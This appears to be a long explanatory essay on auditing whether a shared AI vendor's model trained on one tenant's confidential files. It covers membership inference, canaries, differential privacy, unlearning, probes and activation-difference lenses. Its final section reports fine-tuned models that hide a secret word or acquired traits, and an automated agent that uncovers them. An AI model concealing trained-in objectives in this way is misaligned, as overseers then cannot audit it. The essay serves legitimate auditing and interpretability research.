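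Results are higher for models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. Chen, Ma and colleagues split each of four datasets in half, fine-tuned six models on one half and quizzed them on both. The average AUC was 0.873, even though the quiz needs only the models' answers. Their rule is lenient, however, because a document counts as a member if the model answers at least two of its four questions correctly. If each question has four options, guessing meets that threshold 26 percent of the time, so about a quarter of B's unused documents could count as members by chance.

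In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compare how well a fine-tuned model and its base model predict each word of a text. They found that the largest improvements in prediction are a poor sign that the text was used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on contracts, for example, makes common contract terms more predictable in every contract, including those not used. Because these few large improvements dominate an average over the whole document, the method slides short windows along the text and counts each window as one vote, so that no single word can decide the outcome. Over eleven datasets, it reached an average AUC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier method. At a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it found 14.6 percent of the texts used in fine-tuning, up from 5.2 percent.

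That is real progress, but an auditor would still struggle to use the method. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 of B's documents, of which the vendor used 100. The method would flag about 15 of the 100 used documents and miss the other 85. It would also wrongly flag about 9 of the 900 unused ones. It also requires word probabilities from both the fine-tuned model and the base model, which many commercial services do not provide.

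A document's score is also a poor guide to whether the model has stored its secrets. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, scored each token separately and found that the average score of a text had little relation to the average score of its private parts, such as passport numbers and email addresses. In the two texts with the highest overall scores, the model had mainly memorised ordinary wording. B's memo could score low because most of its sentences are unremarkable, even if the model has stored the memo's one secret figure.

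### When dates and topics give the answer away

Some published results on pretraining data look far better than these. Niu and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 on short Wikipedia passages, using only the models' text output.

| Model | AUC | Members found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.663 | 22.1% |

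The test set, WikiMIA-25, succeeds WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members are articles from after the start of 2023. The dates make it nearly certain which articles an older model could have trained on. They also make the articles easy to tell apart without using a language model, since only the newer ones mention recent events. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, a classifier that only counted words, with no access to a language model, found 94.7 percent of WikiMIA's members at a 5 percent false positive rate and did far better than any membership test on the same articles.

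A high score on such a set can therefore mean that the method detects old articles rather than training records. Without a word-counting test on the same passages, nobody can tell how much of the 67 percent for GPT-5-Chat comes from memorisation.

Hallinan and colleagues tried to remove the difference in topic with a harder test set, which paired the pre-2017 summary of a Wikipedia article with a later version of the same summary. The table shows the AUC for their main measure.

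| Model | Different articles | Versions of the same article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The OpenAI models' scores fell almost to chance, though LLaMA's did not change. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because edited summaries still share text with the versions in the training data, which makes them harder to recognise as non-members. An auditor would have the same difficulty with successive drafts of a contract.

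Differences like these can also affect tests of fine-tuning. Hallinan and colleagues scored 0.72 to 0.85 on the fine-tuning data of TÜLU, a family of open models, but their non-members came from other datasets, which TÜLU's developers had considered and left out. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied simple classifiers that do not use the target model to several recent benchmarks, including those of Hallinan and colleagues, and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. In *OLMo-Detect*, deliberately mismatching the groups shifted some methods' AUCs by up to 0.42.

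B's auditor could easily make the mistake of comparing the old merger files, which the vendor may have used, with files B wrote after the training date. The newer files concern different deals and may use different templates, so the scores would differ even if the vendor had used neither group.

Testing a whole collection at once, called dataset inference, does not remove this problem. It combines many weak signals into a strong one, which suits B because B cares more about its files as a whole than about any single page. But averaging over a thousand documents reduces only random error. A systematic difference in date or style remains, and the larger sample makes it look more significant. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such tests also need known members and non-members, plus separate data for setting the threshold.

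### Why a high score cannot prove training on a document

Suppose the auditor finds perfectly matched documents. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that even this would not give B convincing evidence against a vendor. The relevant false-positive rate is the probability that the test would flag B's memo $x$ if the vendor had trained without it:

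$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr\big[\text{the test flags } x \text{ in the model } T(D\setminus\{x\})\big].$$

The probability is taken over the random choices made in training. To measure it, the auditor would need many models trained without the memo, but an auditor of a commercial model cannot train even one.

Auditors usually estimate the false-positive rate as the share of other documents left out of training that the test flags in the one model they have. But a model can behave oddly on one document for reasons unrelated to training on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an example in which a model trained without $x$ still has an even chance of assigning $x$ a high probability, but never assigns one to the comparison documents. The measured false-positive rate is then zero, while the true rate for $x$ is one half.

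Comparing a final document with its unused drafts seems better, because they share a subject and author, but the final document can influence other texts. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web, but on none of her books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability because of all the reviews and encyclopedia articles about him. B's memo is private, but its figures may have gone into emails, drafts that B sent to A, and eventually a press release. The model could therefore assign the final terms of the deal a higher probability than the rejected ones without having trained on the memo.

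Membership inference still has uses despite this argument. A vendor who can retrain the model can measure the right quantity, and researchers can measure it for their own models. A high score is also a good reason to ask the vendor questions, though it does not prove where the model's information came from. A low score from tests this weak is poor evidence that the memo was left out.

### Planting a random record

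B can make up for the missing comparison by placing a random nine-digit number, called a canary, in its files before training and recording the date. If the vendor trains on the files, the model should assign that number a higher probability than other nine-digit numbers in the same position.

Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of all numbers that B might have drawn. The auditor ranks them by the probability that the model gives each one, or estimates the rank from a sample, and declares a leak if B's number is among the top $k$. If the vendor did not train on the number, the model does not depend on which number B drew, and so

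$$\mathrm{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}.$$

The proof is that any fixed model has at most $k$ numbers in its top $k$, and B was equally likely to draw each of the $|\mathcal X|$ candidates. It holds regardless of how the vendor trained the model or how oddly the model treats certain numbers. To keep the false-positive rate at 1 percent, the auditor requires the canary to rank in the top 1 percent.

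The same reasoning works without word probabilities. The auditor can prompt the model with the text before the canary and collect $k$ different guesses. If the model is independent of B's choice, the chance that any of the guesses is the number is at most $k$ in a billion.

The test is sound only if B chooses truly at random and the number does not spread to other texts. A meaningless string in a place that nobody reads therefore works better than an invented client whose name might turn up in someone's email. Zhang, Das and colleagues describe two other sound designs. One is a watermark, a slight preference for certain words set by a random key, which is detectable in a trained model even if only about 5 percent of the training text carries it. The other is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a passage so long and distinctive that it could hardly have produced it by chance.

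To test tenant separation, the auditor would search for B's canary through A's account. If the search finds it, B's files reached a model that serves A, even if the vendor's records indicate otherwise. If the search does not find it, the vendor may have left the files out, or the model may have stored too little about a string that appeared only once, as Tan and colleagues' adapter did. The break-up fee may appear in twenty documents, so the model could have stored the fee even if it did not store the canary.

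Researchers make canaries easier to detect by designing their content and repeating them in the training data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) keeps only generated canaries whose endings are moderately unlikely according to a language model. It then replaces some fine-tuning examples with several copies of each canary and shuffles them in before training.

### What a test can reveal about differential privacy

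Canaries are also a way to check a vendor's claim of differential privacy. In the form that most training methods use, a training method $T$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[T(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance, often about one in 100,000, and setting it to zero gives the basic form.

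Take $S$ to be all the models in which a certain test flags the canary. If $D$ contains the canary and $D'$ does not, the left-hand probability is the test's detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), and the right-hand one is its false-positive rate. Rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a vendor trains 100 small models with a canary and 100 without it, and the test flags 40 of the first hundred and 2 of the second. Ignoring $\delta$, the estimate is $\ln(0.40/0.02)\approx3.0$. Both rates are uncertain with so few models, so we take the low end of the 95 percent interval for the first rate and the high end for the second, which gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of about 1.5. This result casts doubt on a vendor's claim of $\varepsilon=1$ but is consistent with a claim of $\varepsilon=8$.

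Such a test can refute a claim but never confirm it, because a low bound may mean either that the training protects records well or that the test is weak. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) audited a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Enron emails with claimed $\varepsilon$ values of 4 and 8. The lower bounds were mostly above 1 when training changed all the weights, but not always when it changed only a LoRA adapter. This difference does not make adapters safer, since the claimed guarantee was the same. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) shows that the bounds also depend heavily on the canary. On image models trained with the same method, better canaries raised the lower bounds to several times those of earlier work, though the gains were less consistent at $\varepsilon=1$.

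Even a correct guarantee usually covers only one record, whereas B wants protection for all its files. The limit for $k$ records is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, because removing each record can multiply the limit by $e^{\varepsilon}$. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 per record therefore becomes 1,000 for a tenant with 1,000 records. The table shows what this allows in the basic form, where $\delta=0$.

| B's records | Bound for all of them | Highest detection rate allowed at 1% false positives |
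|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 55% |
| 5 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

Once the guarantee has to cover five of B's records, it no longer rules out a nearly perfect test for whether the vendor used B's files. This limits what the vendor can promise, but the actual leakage may be much smaller. If $\delta$ is positive, the guarantee is weaker still for a large group of records, because the allowance $\delta$ also grows with the size of the group.

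To lower the bound for 1,000 records to 1, the vendor would need $\varepsilon=0.001$ per record. It could instead treat everything one tenant contributes as a single record. A model trained this way can still learn what thousands of tenants have in common. But if A and B are the only tenants, training would have to produce almost the same model whether or not B took part, so B would gain little by contributing its files.

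Weaker protection can still make a test less accurate. When Chen, Ma and colleagues added a defence based on differential privacy, their quiz's average AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.708.

### Facts that return after unlearning

A vendor who finds B's information in a shared model may try to remove it by unlearning, which means changing the existing weights so that the model no longer gives certain answers. This takes much less computation than retraining without B's files. Unlearning also helps researchers check outside tests, because they know what the model contained before and can see whether the information is gone when the model stops giving those answers.

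Unlearning often fails to remove facts from a model's weights. Deeb and Roger reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on some of the facts it had unlearned also restored others that were not in the fine-tuning data. This training could hardly have supplied the other facts if the weights had held nothing about them. Later researchers have restored forgotten answers by fine-tuning language models on data that contains none of them, according to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a review of this work.

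*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports such recovery after training on harmless data that does not overlap with the forgotten facts, and attributes it mainly to similar sentence structure. A possible mechanism comes from *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), which examined networks that had learned logical clauses. Erasure often left the weights close to their earlier values, and later training on unrelated clauses moved them largely back along the same path.

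Recovering an answer through further training does not always prove that the weights had kept it, because the training can also teach a model something new or help it guess. The right comparison is again a model that never trained on the facts, given the same further training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison by fine-tuning models again on the forgotten material. Models treated with several common unlearning methods regained it quickly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but a model retrained without the material was even more resistant. The retrained model's recovery has to be measured each time, since it can also regain some of the answers, as it did in the experiments of *When Forgotten Facts Return* on models that represent networks of facts.

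Law firm B faces this risk even without an attacker. A vendor that keeps improving a shared model will fine-tune it on new contracts, many similar in form to B's old ones. That fine-tuning could make B's break-up fee reappear in answers to A after an audit found no trace of it, so the auditor would have to repeat the tests after every update.

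## Probes that look for training records in activations

If the vendor gives the auditor access to the running model as well as an account, the auditor can record activations while the model processes a document and look for traces of training records that never appear in its answers. The usual tool is a small classifier called a probe.

### How to build a probe

Suppose the auditor wants a probe that recognises merger documents. The auditor collects 1,000 documents about mergers, labelled 1, and 1,000 about other matters, labelled 0. The model processes each document in a series of stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. The auditor picks one layer and averages its lists across all the tokens in a document, which gives one list $h$ per document.

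A linear probe multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight of its own, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the known labels as probable as possible. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a document lies along it, the higher the estimated probability that the document is about a merger. With only two activations, $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$, a document at $(1.5,\,0.5)$ gets a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 82 percent, and one at $(0.5,\,1)$ gets a sum of −1 and a probability of 27 percent.

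The auditor then tests the probe on documents not used to fit it. This step is essential because real activations have so many dimensions. With 4,096 activations and 1,600 examples, a linear probe can almost always reproduce every label in the fitting data, even if the labels are random.

### Text in the prompt and text in the weights

A probe can look for B's text in the current context, but a policy layer seldom needs one for this because it can read the prompt. A probe might still have raised an alarm in some of the 74 llama.cpp trials in which the server restored the wrong conversation but the answer contained no secret, though an ownership check would have been simpler.

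Finding out whether the vendor trained on B's memo is much harder. The auditor feeds the memo to the model, so the activations depend on the memo's words whether or not the vendor trained on it. The probe has to detect the much smaller effect of training on how the model processes those words. The probe also tests only documents the auditor already has, and it does not detect stored facts that no prompt has activated.

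### How the choice of comparison texts changes the result

In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) built probes for this second task. They used Pythia and GPT-Neo, two families of open models with known pretraining data and up to 12 billion parameters. For most datasets they took 1,000 members (texts used in training) and 1,000 non-members, held out a fifth, and fitted a separate probe at every layer. They call the probes linear but built them as small neural networks, which can also fit curved boundaries. They report the AUC of the best layer.

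On WikiMIA, which separates members from non-members by date, the probe scored 0.99, but simple rules that use only the text had already scored 0.987. On sets divided by date, Pythia's layers 3 to 5 were enough for good results. Early layers stay close to the individual words, so this too suggests that the probe detected recent subjects. On one set of scientific papers, the probe scored 0.93 and the text rules scored 0.68. This gap still doesn't establish that the probe detected membership, because activations describe a text's subject and period much more fully than simple rules can.

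A second benchmark, MIMIR, comes in versions that differ in how much wording the non-members share with the members. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues ran their probes on three versions. The table gives the AUC for the largest Pythia model, with the most similar non-members on the left.

| Texts | 80% overlap in 13-word sequences | 20% overlap in 13-word sequences | 20% overlap in 7-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
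| Medical articles | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Computer code | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Wikipedia | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Web pages | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Every column uses the same model, which stores the same information about its training data each time. Only the choice of texts changed, yet the AUC for medical articles rose from 0.58 to 0.98. Most of that 0.98 must therefore come from differences between the two groups of texts.

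The left-hand column is the fairest comparison. Most of its values are low, and even these may be slightly too high. With about 200 held-out texts of each kind, the AUC of a probe that detects nothing varies by about 0.03 around 0.5, so the best of several dozen layers will usually score above 0.5 by chance. The researchers averaged over three runs, which reduces this effect. They don't report a detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

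*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) does give such rates. Its classifier uses attention, the part of the model that computes how much weight to put on each token when processing another. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and the weights from one head form a table called an attention map. The researchers measured how much these maps change from one layer to the next. They also deleted tokens, replaced them or put unrelated text in front, and measured how much the maps shifted. They then trained a small neural network on these measurements, using labelled texts, to tell members from non-members.

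The experiments covered Pythia, GPT-NeoX, OPT and Llama models with 1.4 to 66 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method detected 87.9 percent of the 32-token WikiMIA passages that were in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's training data. The best earlier method tested detected 13.3 percent. The detection rate fell to 61.0 percent for 128-token passages, and most legal documents are far longer than 128 tokens.

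The MIMIR results are more informative because of WikiMIA's date problem. With Pythia models, the stronger version of the method found 42 to 51 percent of members on average, at a 1 percent false positive rate. Detection varied widely by type of text. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the method found 99.3 percent of mathematics problems and 95.4 percent of code samples, but 20.7 percent of Wikipedia texts and 6.3 percent of web pages.

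The highest figures are probably due in large part to comparison texts that were easy to tell apart from the training data. In Zaree and colleagues' experiment, a simple score based on the text's probability reached an AUC of 0.86 for mathematics. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues reported an AUC of only 0.49 for a nearly identical scoring method, using a larger Pythia model and the version of MIMIR with the most overlap. Zaree and colleagues also tested Pythia models trained without duplicate texts, which should reduce memorisation, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.03. The researchers conclude that removing duplicates is too weak a defence, but a classifier that mainly separated kinds of text would give the same result.

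In another experiment, Zaree and colleagues used their classifier to rank texts that GPT-2 had generated. One of the top-ranked texts, with a perfect score of 1.0, was an alphabetical list of countries. Such lists appear on many web pages. A standard clause in B's contracts could score just as high because many other firms use it.

### Changing the weights for a moment

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, intervene in the model instead of only observing it. They take a question with a proposed answer and change all the weights slightly in the direction that makes the answer less likely:

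$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(\theta;x,y).$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the question and $y$ for the answer. The loss $\mathcal L$ is high when the model gives the answer a low probability, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01. Before and after the step, the researchers record the loss, the model's raw score for the answer, and the position of the activations along one random direction. The seventh measurement is the total distance the activations moved. A logistic regression, which has the same form as the linear probe above, classifies the pair from these seven numbers. The researchers restore the original weights before testing the next pair.

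The researchers tested the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, the 2.7-billion GPT-Neo and the 4-billion Gemma-3 on three question-and-answer datasets. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.9998. This looks like the most promising result for B, because the members came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. But the researchers fine-tuned the models specifically to make them memorise these facts. They report no detection rate at a low false-positive rate, and with about 100 non-members in each test set, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would depend on a single error.

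The non-members are a bigger problem. Some were facts from after the model's original training, and others paired a question with a plausible but wrong answer. A model that was never trained on the member pairs may still assign "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" as the capital of France, so a classifier could score well by separating true answers from false ones.

The researchers' analysis makes this more plausible. When they left out all measurements taken after the weights were changed, Llama's AUC on WikiMIA questions fell only from 0.960 to 0.950. They conclude that most of the signal is already present before the change.

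| Method | Access to the model | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| LUMIA | Activations at every layer | Not reported |
| AttenMIA | Attention maps from every layer and head | 6% to 99% on Pythia 6.9B, depending on the texts |
| G-Drift | Weights, gradients and permission to change the weights temporarily | Not reported |

A policy layer that exchanges text with a vendor's model has none of this access. The vendor would have to run the probe or let an auditor run it on the vendor's machines.

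### Who supplies the known examples?

All three methods need texts already known to be members or non-members. Researchers can get these for open models, or create them by fine-tuning a model. For a commercial model, the labels have to come from the vendor's list of training documents. If that list is complete, B can look up its memo there and needs no probe. If it is incomplete, some of the supposed non-members are members, and the auditor has fitted the probe to wrong labels. Shi and colleagues reduced this risk in *OLMo-Detect* by searching the published training corpus for every non-member, which an outsider cannot do with a commercial vendor's data.

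B could produce reliable labels by writing several hundred pairs of similar dummy records before training. For each pair, it would toss a coin to decide which record to put in its files and withhold the other. If the vendor trains on the files, the auditor can fit a probe to half of the pairs and test it on the rest. The coin toss ensures that the two groups of records do not differ systematically in topic or date. A probe that beats chance on the test pairs is good evidence that the model was trained on the files, though the dummies may be easier or harder to recognise than B's real documents.

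### Control tasks

Without such a coin toss, the auditor has to find out what the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this question by training probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe was right for 97.2 percent of words and a small neural network for 97.3 percent.

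Hewitt and Liang then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Because grammar doesn't help predict these tags, a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

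| Probe | Grammar | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network handled nonsense almost as well as grammar, so its 97.3 percent is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

Later researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can contain nothing useful for a random task. That paper's probe scored 74 percent on such a task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests had indicated the opposite. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from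 the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting models, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy.

The control for a membership probe has to keep the suspected shortcut, such as topic, while removing the effect of membership. Giving each document a random label would not work, because no probe can predict a random label for a document it has never seen. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a suitable design for probes that predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will work when inserted into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored 0.26 to 0.28 AUC higher than these controls on average. An auditor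 could likewise shuffle the membership labels among documents with the same topic and date.

The vendor can provide an even better control for fine-tuning by supplying the model from before it. Suppose a probe separates B's used and unused files with an AUC of 0.85 on the fine-tuned model, and a probe fitted in the same way scores 0.80 on the earlier model. The earlier model had not trained on any of the files, so the 0.80 must come from differences between the texts themselves, and only the remaining 0.05 could reflect the fine-tuning.

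Ranjan and colleagues compared a model trained on one fact, the location of the Eiffel Tower, with a model not trained on it. Along their random direction, the trained model's activations moved by about 0.99 and the other's by 0.05 to 0.09. But elsewhere they write that memorised samples move less than others, and they report averages that fit this. Zaree and colleagues also write in one passage that memorised texts shift more, and in another that they shift less. A classifier fitted to labelled examples will use a difference in either direction, so a high score does not show why the method works.

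### Encrypted text and usable information

Now suppose a probe finds no difference between B's files and other texts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a way to state what this means. They measure information relative to $\mathcal V$, the set of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ be the lowest average error, in bits, with which any method in $\mathcal V$ can predict $Y$ from $X$, and let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ be the lowest error without $X$. The usable information is the improvement:

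$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose B's memo sets the break-up fee at either 3 or 4 percent, with equal probability. Someone who has not read the memo lacks one bit of information, which any simple classifier can extract from the plain text. If B encrypts the memo with RSA, a common encryption scheme, the bit is still there, because unlimited computing power could recover the text. But the encrypted memo contains almost no usable information for an ordinary text classifier until someone decrypts it.

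Processing a message can never add Shannon information about something else, but it can increase usable information by converting the message into a form that an observer can use. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies this to the representations that a model learns, which may contain more usable information than the original text.

Something similar can happen inside a model without encryption. Suppose two activations are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the vendor trained on a document exactly when the two activations differ.

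| First activation | Second activation | Used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

Each of the two activations equals 1 for half of the documents used in training and half of the others, so neither is informative alone. The best linear probe of the kind described above gives every document a probability of 50 percent, so its usable information is zero. A small neural network could classify every document correctly.

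A failed probe shows only that this class of probe, fitted to these examples at this layer, could not extract a training record from the activations. The model's later layers can do far more computation than a linear probe, so they could still use the same activations to produce tenant B's figure in an answer to tenant A.

A more powerful probe would miss less, but it generally needs more examples and, as Hewitt and Liang found, can memorise more. In the bounds that Xu and colleagues derive, the possible error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

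### Screening 10,000 records

Suppose the auditor has a probe that detects 40 percent of members and falsely flags 1 percent of non-members. These rates are close to AttenMIA's average on MIMIR. B submits 10,000 records, of which the vendor used 1 percent.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not used | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 139 | 9,861 | 10,000 |

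Only 40 of the 139 alarms, or 29 percent, are correct. Of the 9,861 records without an alarm, 60 are members, so a negative result lowers the chance that a record is a member only slightly, from 1 percent to 0.6 percent.

These chances depend heavily on the detection rate. The next table uses the same 1 percent share of members and 1 percent false alarm rate, and adds three of AttenMIA's detection rates for Pythia 6.9B.

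| Detection rate | Chance of membership after an alarm | Chance of membership after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% (web pages) | 6% | 0.95% |
| 20.7% (Wikipedia) | 17% | 0.80% |
| 40% (example) | 29% | 0.61% |
| 95.4% (code) | 49% | 0.05% |

B's letters and memos are probably more like web pages than code. If so, B would learn almost nothing from a negative result. Running several probes may not help much, because all of them are likely to miss a record that left only a faint trace in the weights.

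The total number of alarms is more informative than any single alarm. If the vendor had used none of the records, the auditor would expect about 100 false alarms, give or take 10, so 139 would be strong evidence that it used some, but only if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If B's writing style raises the rate from 1 to 1.4 percent, the auditor should expect 140 alarms even from a model that never trained on B's files.

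With the vendor's help, the auditor can make a negative result more informative by fine-tuning a copy of the model on some of B's documents and counting how many the probe detects. If it detects 90 percent of them and its false alarm rate is still 1 percent, a negative result for another document would lower the chance that the model was trained on it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. This holds only if the vendor's training left traces as strong as those in the copy. A document that the vendor used once, several updates ago, could have left a much weaker trace.

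## Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

To fit a probe, an auditor needs documents known to be in or out of the training data. The auditor doesn't need them if the vendor kept a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The auditor can then run the same texts, on any subject, through the earlier model and the fine-tuned one, and any difference between their activations comes from the fine-tuning.

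Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) built the Activation Difference Lens on this idea in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The method gives the auditor a sense of what the fine-tuning was about, even if the auditor has no document in mind, but it doesn't test whether a particular memo was in the training data.

### Subtracting one model from the other

Minder and colleagues took 10,000 texts from a general collection of the kind used for pretraining. They ran both models on the first five tokens of each text and recorded the activations at the middle layer. For each token position $j$, they then averaged the difference over all the texts:

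$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j(x_i)-h^{\mathrm{base}}_j(x_i)\Big).$$

Here $N$ is 10,000, $x_i$ is one of the texts, and $h^{\mathrm{ft}}_j$ and $h^{\mathrm{base}}_j$ are the fine-tuned and original models' activations at position $j$.

The averaging matters, as an invented example with two activations and three texts shows.

| Text begins | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Difference |
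|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather" | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.3, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| "In 1987" | (−0.4, 0.5) | (−0.6, 1.3) | (−0.2, 0.8) |
| "My sister" | (0.7, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.5) | (−0.1, 0.6) |
| Average | | | (0.0, 0.7) |

Averaging the changes across texts leaves only what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. The first activation rose for one text and fell for the others, so its changes cancel. The second rose for every text, so its increase remains in the average.

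### Turning the difference into words

The result is still a list of numbers. Minder and colleagues used two existing tools to translate it into words.

A model's last step converts its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The Logit Lens applies this step to the difference between the middle layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, skipping the later layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works only to the extent that the middle layer represents words in the same way as the last one.

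Patchscope uses the model's remaining layers for the translation. The prompt is a pattern of repeated words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. At the middle layer, the researchers replaced the question mark's activation with a scaled copy of the difference. If the model continues the pattern, it outputs the word that the inserted numbers most resemble. The example words can distort the result, so the researchers used three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked high with all three. They also tried 30 scaling factors and had another language model pick the one that gave the most coherent list of tokens.

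They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations at every token while it answered ordinary requests. They used the largest multiple at which the text still made sense.

One of the models was a Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on invented documents full of bad advice about baking cakes, such as using a 450°F oven, butter straight from the freezer and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. On texts unrelated to baking, Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52 percent and the Korean word for "you" 40 percent. "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" had lower probabilities. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began with "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

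### Thirty-three models and an automated investigator

Someone who already knows that the answer is cakes can easily see cakes in a list of words, so Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent, a version of GPT-5 that did not know what the models had learned. It received the top 20 tokens from each tool at each of the five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 requests. In some runs it could also question the models, and each interaction sent the same prompt to both the original and the fine-tuned model. For comparison, other agents got ordinary answers to the 20 requests and no results from the lens.

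The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A smaller language model, GPT-5 mini, was given the true purpose of each fine-tuning and graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 always meant the description contained no valid information. The criteria for the other grades depended on the kind of fine-tuned model.

| What fine-tuning taught | Models | Needed for grade 2 | Needed for grade 5 |
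|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, from invented documents | 20 | The rough topic | Over 75% of the key facts in general form and at least 25% exactly |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 6 | The rough topic, or that the advice is peculiar | The topic, and that such training is unsafe and may cause wider misbehaviour |
| A secret word to protect in a guessing game | 6 | A guess in the right area | The game and the word |
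| A love of cats, from lists of numbers | 1 | Something about animals | A love of a specific animal |

These are the results for three of the agents.

| Agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no interactions | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens, 5 interactions | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens, 50 interactions | 39% | 1% |

(One model in 33 is already 3 percent, so the 1 percent presumably counts individual runs.)

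The gap is large and doesn't seem to depend on the choice of language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5 in the agent's role, and three different graders largely agreed with each other. The agent with the lens identified the love of cats without asking a question, although the training data consisted only of numbers and a search for the word "cat" would have found nothing.

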